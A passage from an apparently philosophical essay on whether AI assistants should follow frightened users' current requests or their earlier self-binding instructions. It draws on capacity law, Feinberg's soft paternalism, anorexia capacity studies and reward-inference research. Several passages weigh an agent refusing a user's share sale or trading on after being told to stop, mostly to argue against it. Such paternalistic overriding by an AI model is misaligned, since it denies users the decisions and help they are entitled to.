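The survey shows that many patients want to bind themselves, but the exact share is uncertain. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list, which included carers, completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Schelling's worry also applies, because people well enough to finish a questionnaire are mostly answering as the self who would write the directive. But many respondents knew what they would be agreeing to. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 62 per cent had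 been in hospital for their mental health, and Hindley and colleagues found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment.

Most respondents also seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only after they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Ana's dread at midnight probably doesn't take away that capacity, so the survey gives only limited support for binding her to her earlier instructions.

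The Netherlands has had legally enforceable self-binding directives since 2008, although few people have made one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees valued being able to act before a crisis became dangerous, but found it hard to judge when the conditions in a directive had been met. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient found it hard to say where that ended and the illness began. Another patient's sister warned staff that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

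### The calm instruction and the later plea

One calm Sunday, Ana writes to her assistant, "Do not answer if I ask about the mole again." At midnight on Wednesday she writes, "Forget what I said. Please just tell me it isn't cancer." The assistant can't follow both instructions, so telling it to defer to Ana isn't enough. If it refuses to answer, it interferes with her present choice, but in a way she asked for.

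Suppose she had written a more careful instruction on Sunday: "Don't discuss the mole with me at night. Wait until nine in the morning. If I tell you it has changed, tell me to see a doctor." The table applies three possible rules to this version and to Chen's ban on buying shares.

| Situation | The latest instruction wins | The calmer instruction wins | The instruction with a release condition wins |
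|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pleads at midnight and nothing has changed | Answer | Wait | Wait until nine |
| Ana writes that the mole is bleeding | Answer | Follow Sunday's instruction, whatever it was | Tell her to see a doctor |
| Chen, calm a year after the crash, asks to buy shares | Buy | Buy | No verdict, because he stated no condition |

If the assistant follows the latest instruction, nobody can get trapped by an old one, and the assistant doesn't have to judge anyone's state of mind. This works well for Chen, but it makes self-binding impossible, because Ana wrote her instruction for the moment when she would want to cancel it.

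Following the calmer instruction would let Ana bind herself, but the assistant would have to detect calm from a few lines of text, and she could learn to plead in a composed tone. Calm people also make mistakes. On Sunday, Ana may have forgotten how bad midnight is. Dina might, during a quiet month, tell her assistant to talk her out of moving if she ever panicked. If her former partner then threatened her, following that instruction would be dangerous.

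A release condition lets Ana decide in advance when her instruction should stop applying. The Dutch interviews suggest choosing conditions that take little judgment to apply, such as "at nine in the morning" rather than "when I've calmed down". Ana might still say that the mole has changed when it hasn't, either to get an answer or because it looks bigger to her at midnight. But the AI would then only advise her to see a doctor, not give her the reassurance she wants.

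Her original instruction had no such condition, and treating it as binding forever would be risky. The assistant could have asked on Sunday when the instruction should lapse and what exceptions to allow. If it didn't, it could remind her on Wednesday of what she wrote and ask whether she wants to keep to it. If she still wants an answer, the assistant should give her one, because a bare "do not answer" doesn't show that she meant to rule out changing her mind.

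### What the later self may have learned

A release condition can't cover everything, and a person may later learn something they didn't know when they wrote the instruction. For example, the clinic may have phoned Ana on Tuesday to say that it had mixed up two patients' results. On Sunday, she would certainly have wanted an exception for that. But the question "What if the doctor missed something?" raises nothing new, because she knew on Sunday that doctors can make mistakes and wrote the instruction anyway. The assistant can ask whether anything has happened since Sunday, which lets her report new facts without reopening discussion of the old ones.

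She may also have learned something about the instruction. On Sunday she expected silence to help her sleep, but after ten nights she may be sleeping worse and searching medical websites until three in the morning. That is evidence against the plan, even if she reports it while frightened. Schelling suspects that some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that giving in would be better, and Ana may reach the same conclusion about her question. Similarly, some patients in the Dutch study revised their directives after a crisis because each episode taught them more about what they wanted.

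So Ana needs a way to cancel the instruction, but not instantly at midnight. She could agree on Sunday that any cancellation takes effect the next morning, with an exception for new medical facts. If she turned out to be right, she would have one bad night because of the delay. If she still wants to cancel at nine on Thursday, the assistant should accept that, even if it expects her to regret it by midnight.

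## Capacity to decide and the limits of paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts interfering with someone for their own good as paternalistic only if that person hasn't consented. If Ana told her assistant on Sunday to stay silent at midnight, it is following her instruction when it does so. Without that instruction, it would be acting paternalistically if it stayed silent because it judged that another answer would be bad for her.

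Few people think paternalism is always wrong, so philosophers mostly argue about which choices others may interfere with. Doctors and judges have sometimes had to decide this in a single evening, while a frightened patient waited.

### The man on the bridge

John Stuart Mill objected to almost all paternalism towards adults, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that a passer-by may forcibly stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill reasoned that liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought people should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

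Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, developed the example into a general position, which he later called *soft paternalism*. It permits people to prevent a self-harming choice only if the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also permits them to prevent fully voluntary choices. A soft paternalist would let the man go once he had heard about the bridge and still wanted to cross, while a hard paternalist might keep hold of him. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism as a reason for criminal laws but accepted soft paternalism, because he thought a nonvoluntary choice is as alien to a person as someone else's choice.

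### Whether fear makes a choice involuntary

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement and clouded judgment make a choice less voluntary, so fear can too. But reduced voluntariness alone doesn't justify intervening. An upset person might do the same thing when calm, and Feinberg sees no reason to stop someone who is upset from walking home along a safe road.

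He would interfere only if the action is plainly self-damaging and most calm people would avoid it. His example is a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would choose this voluntarily. A tribunal should then establish whether the choice is really his by finding out whether he is calm and competent and still wants to do it. It should not judge whether the choice is wise.

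Ben's drive is nothing like this, since calm people take long drives every day. Calm people sometimes sell all their shares too, though less often. Dina's choice is in one way the least voluntary of the four, because a threat forced it on her. But stopping her would only add to the harm, since the danger comes from her former partner, not from the move.

In another of Feinberg's examples, Mr Roe asks Dr Doe for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact and isn't voluntarily choosing the harm. If he says that he wants the harm itself, his answer is so odd that others may presume something is wrong until he convinces them otherwise. But if he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, Feinberg thinks the state generally can't overrule him. In Ben's case, this leads to nearly the same result as Bernheim's rule. An agent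 would correct a false belief about accident rates but accept his trade-off between danger and terror if he was thinking clearly enough to make it.

Feinberg later asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough". Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the required level rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. Chen would therefore need to be thinking more clearly to sell all his retirement savings than to sell a single share. Voluntariness depends on his state when he chooses, so later regret wouldn't make the sale less voluntary.

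Arneson thinks Feinberg's case against hard paternalism fails, because it is fanaticism to rule out a very slight interference that would save someone from an enormous loss. He also thinks Feinberg exaggerates in calling nonvoluntary choices foreign to the person, since a tendency to decide rashly can be part of someone's settled character. Edith's nervousness is part of her character in much the same way. Arneson seems right to reject an absolute rule, but applying his argument requires knowing that the loss would be enormous and the interference slight. An assistant can rarely judge either if it doesn't know what else Chen owns or when he needs the money.

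### How doctors and courts test the ability to decide

Medicine and law use a threshold instead of Feinberg's scale. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Adults who have it may refuse even life-saving treatment, and someone else decides for those who lack it. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) describes the four abilities that American doctors usually assess. Suppose a doctor advises Ana to have a different mole removed, and she refuses.

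- *Understanding*: can she say what the operation involves and what may happen without it?
- *Appreciation*: does she accept that this information applies to her?
- *Reasoning*: can she compare the consequences of having the operation and of refusing it?
- *Expressing a choice*: can she tell the doctor what she has decided?

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test for England and Wales. People lack capacity if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The cause must be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary.

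The Act also contains safeguards against hasty findings of incapacity. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and anyone who disputes this must show that the person more likely than not lacks it. Before concluding that someone can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so, such as explaining things in simple language. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. A finding covers only one matter at one time, so a patient who can't decide about surgery tonight may be able to decide about it tomorrow, or about money tonight.

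Judges haven't always distinguished an unwise decision from an inability to decide. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, describes a man with schizophrenia who believed he was a world-famous doctor and refused the amputation of his gangrenous leg. The court found that the delusion didn't affect this decision and let his refusal stand. But in 1996 another judge inferred a woman's incapacity largely from her choice. She was in labour and said she would rather die than have another caesarean, and her obstetrician thought her fully competent. The judge, who had very little information and no psychiatric evidence, decided that a woman who could accept her own death in those circumstances couldn't be weighing things properly.

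### The needle and the operation

In *Re MB* (1997), three Court of Appeal judges questioned whether he had the evidence to do this and explained how courts should treat fear. Their case concerned MB, a woman of about 23 who was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby at 50 per cent, though MB herself was in little physical danger.

MB agreed to a caesarean and signed the consent form more than once, but she was so frightened of needles that she had refused even blood tests since her first antenatal visit. Between Friday and Tuesday she repeatedly agreed to the operation and refused the injection. An anaesthetist offered to use a mask instead. She accepted, changed her mind after a full explanation of the risks, and then agreed again. At nine on Tuesday evening she got onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away.

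The hospital went to court, and within the hour a judge authorised treatment, by reasonable force if necessary. MB appealed. The Court of Appeal heard her case at eleven that night and dismissed it at about one in the morning.

The judges started from the rule that a competent woman may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational reasons or no reason at all, even if she or her baby will die. They added that panic and irrationality don't amount to incompetence, though they may be evidence of it. Fear of an operation can be a rational reason for refusing it, but fear can also "paralyse the will". To decide which had happened to MB, they relied on a psychiatrist who had seen her that evening. He described a phobia but no psychiatric disorder, and he had no doubt that she understood the caesarean and wanted it. He said that at the sight of the needle or mask she became "quite unable to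 consider anything else". The judges concluded that she was temporarily incompetent.

The judges then had to consider her best interests. MB wanted the baby to be born alive, and the psychiatrist expected her to suffer lasting harm if it died or was disabled, but not from the injection. The judges said they had no power to weigh the baby's own interests against hers. In the morning she signed another consent form and cooperated fully, so nobody had to use force. She had a healthy boy.

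The decision is persuasive because MB had asked for the operation herself, so nobody had to guess what she wanted. Her fear stopped her from going through with it. Her cooperation afterwards is weaker evidence of her wishes, because she signed the last form after hearing that the doctors could go ahead without it. Her lawyer also reasonably argued that the hospital had known about the phobia for some time and could have assessed her properly before the emergency.

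Fear and danger aren't enough to justify overriding a person's decision unless the person is found to lack capacity. In *MS, R (on the application of) v Collins and Another* (1998), doctors had delivered a woman's baby by caesarean against her will. The Court of Appeal held that she was entitled to refuse the operation even if her life or the baby's depended on it, and even if others found her decision morally repugnant.

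For a time, MB could think only about the needle. Most frightened users can still think about more than what they fear. Ben can be afraid of flying and still compare the price of a ticket with that of a tank of petrol, and Chen can panic about his savings and still explain when he needs them.

### Anorexia as the hard case

MB's panic came on suddenly and interrupted a plan she already had. In anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people dangerously restrict their food, fear of gaining weight can last for years and become part of how a person decides what matters. Banner discusses a severely ill patient who understands tube feeding and agrees that he may die without it, but refuses it.

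English courts often find that such patients lack capacity. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, cite the case of a woman known as E, who could understand the information about treatment. The judge found that she couldn't weigh it, because her fear of weight gain "overpowers all other thoughts". Official guidance on the Act likewise says that a patient's compulsion not to eat may be too strong for them to ignore.

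Structured tests are less conclusive. The most widely used is the MacCAT-T, an interview that covers the four abilities. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* explains that the interviewer assesses how patients reach a decision, not which decision they reach. Elzakkers and colleagues compared the interview with clinicians' judgments in 70 women with anorexia, who had been ill for almost nine years on average. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* (Yager, Gaudiani and Treem, 2022) quotes their results. Clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, compared with 43 and 25 by the interview.

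By either method, most of the women could make their own decisions about treatment. But although the totals were similar, the methods often disagreed about individuals. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, reports that 48 per cent of the women whose clinicians found diminished capacity had full capacity according to the interview. Together with the totals, this implies that the two methods disagreed about 24 of the 68 women who had both assessments. They agreed about the other 44, but assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have produced agreement about roughly 37.

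*Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa* reports that women with diminished capacity were more seriously ill at follow-up than the others, though this may partly reflect how ill they were to begin with. But trained clinicians' judgments differed from the results of a standard interview for a third of the patients in a specialist centre, so we should not expect a chatbot's impression of a stranger's capacity to be very reliable.

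### Pathological values and the ability to value

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues suggested that the usual tests of capacity miss some patients' *pathological values*, or values that come from the disorder. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* gives the example of patients who come to regard being thin as more important than life. They may reason soundly from that value to refusing treatment. But the argument is that if the illness produced the value and recovery would remove it, the refusal is a symptom and doctors needn't treat it as the patient's own decision.

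Many doctors seem to share this view. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* found that 85 per cent of psychiatrists rejected the statement that doctors should not use compulsory powers when patients clearly believe that anorexia's advantages outweigh its disadvantages. Takimoto gave 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States the same description of a patient who refused treatment, and between 23 and 35 per cent in each country said the patient lacked capacity. In Britain and the United States, 77 per cent of the physicians who said this considered pathological values important in assessing capacity, compared with 57 per cent of the other physicians.

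The main objection is that clinicians should not decide which values are correct, a principle that Harcarik and colleagues call *value neutrality*. Some religious believers also rank something above survival, and Banner doubts that any standard can separate pathological values from legitimate but unusual ones. Asking where a value came from doesn't help much either, because few people would call Edith's dependability a symptom even if it began with anxiety.

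Neutrality is hard to maintain, though. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the path of a lorry after someone warns him that it is running red lights. Banner says we would conclude that he hadn't weighed the warning, because we assume he wants to live and ought to have responded differently. She argues that assessors make this kind of judgment whenever they decide whether a patient has "used or weighed" information. They may describe it as a judgment about how the patient decided, but they need some idea of which responses are reasonable.

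Craigie and Davies think unacknowledged value judgments affect the courts too. They describe Ms X, who had anorexia and severe alcohol dependence. A judge found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to decide about her drinking, partly because she varied how much she drank and knew that drinking could kill her. Craigie and Davies argue that judges could have treated alcohol dependence as a compulsion that prevents people from weighing information, as they do with anorexia.

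Harcarik and colleagues try to take values into account without judging their content. They propose adding a fifth ability, the *ability to value*, with four parts.

| Part of the ability | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Having relevant values | A severely depressed patient doesn't care whether they live or die |
| Having access to them | Fear of a needle drives out everything else, including an earlier wish for treatment |
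| Reasoning with them | A patient keeps agreeing to a pacemaker and refusing it, depending on the mood of the moment |
| Acting on the result | A patient with anorexia decides to eat some melon but can't |

On this account, an assessor can recognise a problem in the patient who wants the melon without deciding whether thinness is worth having. To avoid mistaking eccentricity for incapacity, Harcarik and colleagues also require that the impairment be substantial and that there be good reason to think a dysfunction of the mind or brain caused it. They apply the account to a person who feels that a healthy leg is alien and wants it amputated. They find no impairment in the ability to value if the person has thought through life with and without the leg and acts on the conclusion.

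The same reasoning seems to apply to a patient with anorexia who has no inner conflict and always puts thinness before survival, since that patient appears to have values, use them and act on them. The proposal therefore helps with patients who are in conflict, but not with the case that most troubles those who believe in pathological values. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum doubts that new criteria will improve practice unless different assessors can apply them consistently. Harcarik and colleagues accept that they have no data on this yet, and that an assessor may struggle to distinguish a patient who lacks a value from one who has it but can't access it.

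Even when a patient lacks the capacity to decide, compulsory treatment may not help. Yager and colleagues cite a series of 109 patients under compulsory treatment for eating disorders, in which doctors ended 24 per cent of the orders because the treatment wasn't helping. Supporters of compulsion point out that many patients are grateful afterwards. Yager and colleagues reply that doctors remember the gratitude of those who recovered and overlook the suffering of those who died despite treatment.

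### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant can follow several of these rules without diagnosing anyone. It can presume that a frightened user is able to decide, and if the user is confused, it can explain more clearly before it considers refusing. It can limit any doubt to one decision at one time, so that Chen's panic on Monday doesn't count against his order on Friday or his choice of dentist. It can also remember that a foolish request isn't evidence that the user can't decide.

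An AI agent is much less able to determine that someone lacks capacity. In a single evening MB saw a midwife, an anaesthetist, her own doctor and a psychiatrist, and a lawyer argued her case before a court and then an appeal court. Chen's agent may have only two sentences from him. It has no legal authority to decide that he lacks capacity, and if it gets this wrong he can't appeal before the market closes. Doctors who find incapacity must also work out what is best for the patient, considering the patient's wishes and values and whether capacity is likely to return, and an agent that merely refuses to sell hasn't done this.

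But an assistant's intervention is usually much milder than operating on a person who objects. If it declines to book Ben's drive, he can book it himself. Capacity law gives competent patients a nearly unlimited right to refuse treatment, but lets them choose only among the treatments that doctors offer. Most requests to an assistant resemble Mr Roe's request for a drug more than MB's refusal of a needle, so the assistant needs less justification for declining than a surgeon needs for going ahead. An order to stop is more like MB's refusal. If Chen tells his agent to stop trading and it continues for his own good, it is imposing something on him, much as the surgeon would be.

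Declining is mild only if the user can get help elsewhere. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it isn't clear that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. Chen does have a claim to his savings. If the agent is his only quick way to reach them, its refusal keeps him in the market against his will. If Dina has nobody else to ask, an assistant's refusal may leave her where her former partner can find her.

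## Whether an observer can tell a bias from a value

Ben's agent sees only that he has asked to travel by car. His request depends on what he wants and on how he gets from wanting to choosing, including his beliefs, reasoning and fear. A clear-headed man who dislikes flying would make the same request as a man who wants to arrive quickly but panics at the booking page. To know whether Ben's preference is distorted, the agent has to infer both what he wants and how he chooses from the request alone.

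### Goals and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't tell a bias from a value using behaviour alone. It describes a person's goals with a *reward function*, R, which scores each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns those goals into behaviour, including intelligence, habits and biases. The person's *policy*, π, is what they would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given those goals, produces exactly that behaviour.

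For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4, and measuring the 12 more precisely won't tell you which.

At least four explanations fit Ben's request.

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What would serve him |
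|---|---|---|
| To avoid flying | Rationally | The drive |
| To arrive quickly and safely | Fear misleads him | The flight |
| To avoid driving | He always picks the option he likes least | The flight |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Either |

Seeing more of Ben's behaviour, such as the flights he books when he is calm, would not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Each explanation can be extended to fit the calm bookings. For example, Ben could be rational and dislike flying only on the days when he is afraid. In general, an observer can award one point for whatever Ben does in each situation and none for anything else, and then describe him as a perfect maximiser of points. The observer can also reverse both the scores and the planner, and so describe Ben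 as failing at everything he wants while behaving in exactly the same way.

An agent that can't narrow down Ben's goals can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits Ben's behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Anyone who has a pair that fits Ben can use it to compute his policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs are hardly longer than the policy. A program for "Ben wants nothing and does what he does" needs his policy and a line or two more. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so an observer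 who prefers simpler pairs still can't distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to say how much fear affects Ben's choices and in which situations. Psychologists know, for example, that an irrelevant number can raise the price people will pay for something, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need such details for every bias. This claim about length is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The formal results also assume that nobody has rigged the programming language to make the sensible explanation short. But even if the sensible explanation were as simple as the strange ones, the agent would still be unable to choose between them.

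An observer needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. If we assume that people seldom choose what they like least, we can remove the perverse Ben from the table. If we also assume that strong fear tends to make people overrate danger, the misled Ben becomes more likely.

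People use such assumptions all the time. If someone opens a door, looks inside, closes it and walks away, we guess that they were looking for something and didn't find it. Baker (2017) describes a computer model that similarly infers beliefs and desires together from behaviour. In two experiments, its inferences closely matched those of human participants. The model can do this because it is built on the assumption that people plan rationally given what they believe.

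An observer can easily overlook how much they have assumed. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. We could find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann add in a footnote that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way. One is presumably that Alice wants the same thing in both games.

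The theorem shows that the agent's developers have to bring in a view about what people are like, as Bernheim did when he decided that a misunderstanding counts as a mistake and a change of weight does not. It doesn't rule out an agent knowing what Ben wants.

### Three ways to change the price of chocolate

These assumptions can come from judgments that most people share. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three cases, each of which changes one detail of a sale of chocolates.

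- *A number.* Buyers look at the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars. They then name the price they would really pay, and those with higher digits name higher prices.
- *A rude seller.* One seller is polite and the other is very rude. Armstrong expects people to pay the rude one less.
- *The taste.* One batch is delicious and the other is disgusting, and people pay more for the delicious one.

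In each case a single detail changes the price, so the behaviour has the same form. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. People would disagree about the rude seller, because his manners don't change the chocolates but buyers may reasonably care whom they buy from. Armstrong hopes that AI systems could learn these distinctions from how people judge themselves and each other.

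Ben's fear could resemble any of the three. If he refuses to fly because the booking page happened to show a headline about a crash on another continent, the headline works much like the digits. If he refuses because he would spend two hours in terror, the terror is more like a bad taste. A general unease about trusting a pilot he has never met with his life is closer to the rude seller, and people will disagree about whether an assistant should try to talk him out of it.

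Shared judgments are least helpful in those middle cases. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An assistant that learned from majority opinion might attribute Edith's second lock to bias only because most people wouldn't bother with one.

### The inversion problem

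Companies face this difficulty whenever they use behaviour to estimate what people want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner loves Doritos and will finish any bag within reach, so they have always kept just a few small ones. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. Its prediction of what the owner would eat was correct, but the owner wanted to eat fewer Doritos.

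They call this an *inversion problem*, because the designer has to reason backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data don't record. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, expresses the difficulty as a formula:

P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M)

Here B is the behaviour, M the mental state and C the context. How likely someone is to behave in a certain way depends on their circumstances as well as on what they think and want. The course gives the example of two academics who review papers for a conference. One is a professor with little teaching who writes 800 words per review. The other is a junior researcher who works sixty hours a week, writes reviews at midnight and averages 400 words. A system that saw only the word counts might conclude that the professor is more thorough.

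Similarly, a system could learn to predict Ana's next midnight message from her earlier ones without learning whether she wants an answer.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan think a designer can get closer to telling a bias from a value by comparing behaviour that people control to different degrees. An audit of Facebook found that the algorithm that orders posts ranked them lower when they came from friends of another race or religion. In surveys, though, users said they valued these posts about as much as those from friends of their own group. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure increased the bias. These findings suggest that the ranking had picked up quick reactions that users wouldn't endorse.

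An agent could similarly give more weight to the journeys Ben plans over a week than to those he books in a minute. But if the agent has never seen him without fear, this wouldn't show what he would choose in that state. To infer that, it needs an assumption about whether the effect of fear shrinks steadily or levels off as he takes longer to plan. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that psychologists mostly predict the direction of such effects and rarely their size. But they also argue that an imperfect correction can be useful. The pantry would help its owner just by treating the Doritos as ambiguous while still restocking the vegetables.

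### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Many systems that infer goals from behaviour assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people usually choose what is best for them and make random errors. But frightened people's errors aren't random. Nearly all of Ben's, for example, favour the car.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how this assumption affects inferences about people's goals. They used simulated people because nobody can check the answer against a real person's true goals. Each simulated person had a known goal and a known bias, such as pessimism or short-sightedness, and a program tried to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. When the program treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right type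 of bias, even if it had the strength wrong.

They also found that a bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In one simulation, a far-sighted driver changed lanes in the same way however much they cared about speed, so an observer could not infer how much they cared from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake only if they cared about speed a great deal. Ben's fear could be informative in the same way. If the agent knows that he greatly overrates the danger of flying and he still books a flight to his sister's birthday, it learns much more about how much the birthday matters to him than it would from the same booking by a relaxed traveller.

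That is encouraging only if the agent can get the bias roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate the agent's model of a person must be. They could construct hypothetical people who differed only very slightly from the model but whose inferred goals were still badly wrong, so in the worst case only a perfect model is enough. These cases were contrived, however, because the people departed from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

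Hong and colleagues proved that, in better-behaved cases, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most 2/c times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, where c is larger when behaviour singles out one goal more sharply. Halving the gap therefore halves this bound. The proof assumes, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as a goal grows more important, it doesn't become more attractive again as the goal's importance grows further. They give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails.

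They also had ten people play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and used a program to infer where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimates improved as its model of the players did, with no sudden failures. But the proof assumes that the data point to a single goal, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Their results suggest that an agent with a nearly correct model of Ben's fear would usually do fairly well, but don't show how the agent could find that model.

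False beliefs are probably the most common way for the model to be wrong. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran an experiment in which 211 people, mostly students, helped an elf called Elfie plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edge. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie move.

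Participants who believed the edges were dangerous steered her further from them. They did so whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or placed obstacles to stop her, and whether the pictures showed grass or ice. A program built to assume that everyone knew the true conditions could misclassify this caution as a liking for long walks. Developers who train assistants on people's judgments likewise risk mistaking the effects of people's beliefs for their preferences.

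The participants had no reason to be frightened, so the experiment concerns beliefs about danger, not fear. It was also a simple game with a very blunt instruction. Still, Shaheen and colleagues describe a problem that resembles Ben's. A cautious user can prevent a system from ever trying a safe shortcut, so neither of them sees evidence that it is safe. If Ben's agent always books the car, it will have no record of a flight that went well.

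### Questions that separate the explanations

An agent that can talk to Ben doesn't have to rely on old bookings. If it makes a few ordinary assumptions about people, it can look for questions that Ben would answer differently depending on which likely explanation is true.

| Why Ben asks for the drive | If he sees the real accident rates | If a course would cure his panic on board |
|---|---|---|
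| He thinks planes often crash | He may switch to the flight | He still drives |
| He expects to be terrified on board | He still drives | He may switch to the flight |
| He hates airports and likes the scenery | He still drives | He still drives |

Two questions would separate these three explanations, if Ben understands the figures and answers honestly. He could also have more than one reason, in which case he might change his mind only if given both the figures and the course. And he might switch just because the agent sounds encouraging, as people did in Bernheim's experiment on compound interest.

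The agent can also ask him to choose in several moods. If he prefers the car both when he is calm and when he is frightened, momentary panic probably doesn't explain his choice, but a settled false belief still could. If his choice varies with his mood, the agent knows that fear affects it but still has to decide which choice to trust.

Stated reasons can further narrow the possible explanations for a choice. A system that learns only which of two options someone preferred may fix on an incidental feature of that option. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added a stated reason to each comparison. Their system judged new options up to 1.5 times as accurately as other systems when the accidental pattern no longer held. If Ben said, "I'd rather drive because I can stop when I feel sick", his agent would know to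 consider trains with quiet carriages, whereas it might infer from his choice of the car alone that he likes motorways.

People aren't always right about their own reasons, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people who judge AI responses often fail to notice when an experimenter has replaced the response they chose with the one they rejected. Someone who accepts a choice they never made could presumably give reasons for it too. Ben's account of why he wants to drive is evidence, but the agent should check it against what he does when the reason no longer applies.

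Regret is harder to use because it depends on how things turn out. Chen will probably regret selling if share prices recover, even if the decision was sensible, and he will be pleased if they collapse, even if he sold in a panic. Asking him the next morning, before prices have moved much, would be more informative because the outcome couldn't be the cause of any regret he already felt.

### Past choices or written instructions?

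*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people say they want or from what they have chosen. In the study, 267 Americans chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

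The agent that saw past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent that read the instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 per cent of the time, so neither source added much. Just two past choices could be as useful as the instructions if they came from the less obvious problems. When the model wrote the instructions after looking at a person's choices, the score rose to 73 per cent, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words.

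Results varied widely between participants. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the agent that suited them better, which is not reliably better than chance. Choices had the greatest advantage for people who often departed from the standard theory of rational choice, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

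Ellis and Huang's measure of success is a problem when the user is frightened. They counted an agent as right when it predicted what the person would choose next, so an agent that reproduced someone's bias exactly would get a perfect score. That is reasonable for lotteries with stated odds, but it would also give a high score to an agent that had seen Ben cancel ten flights and never offered him another. His written instruction, "get me to my sister's birthday even if I make a fuss", might predict his next booking badly but describe what he wants much better than his cancellations do.

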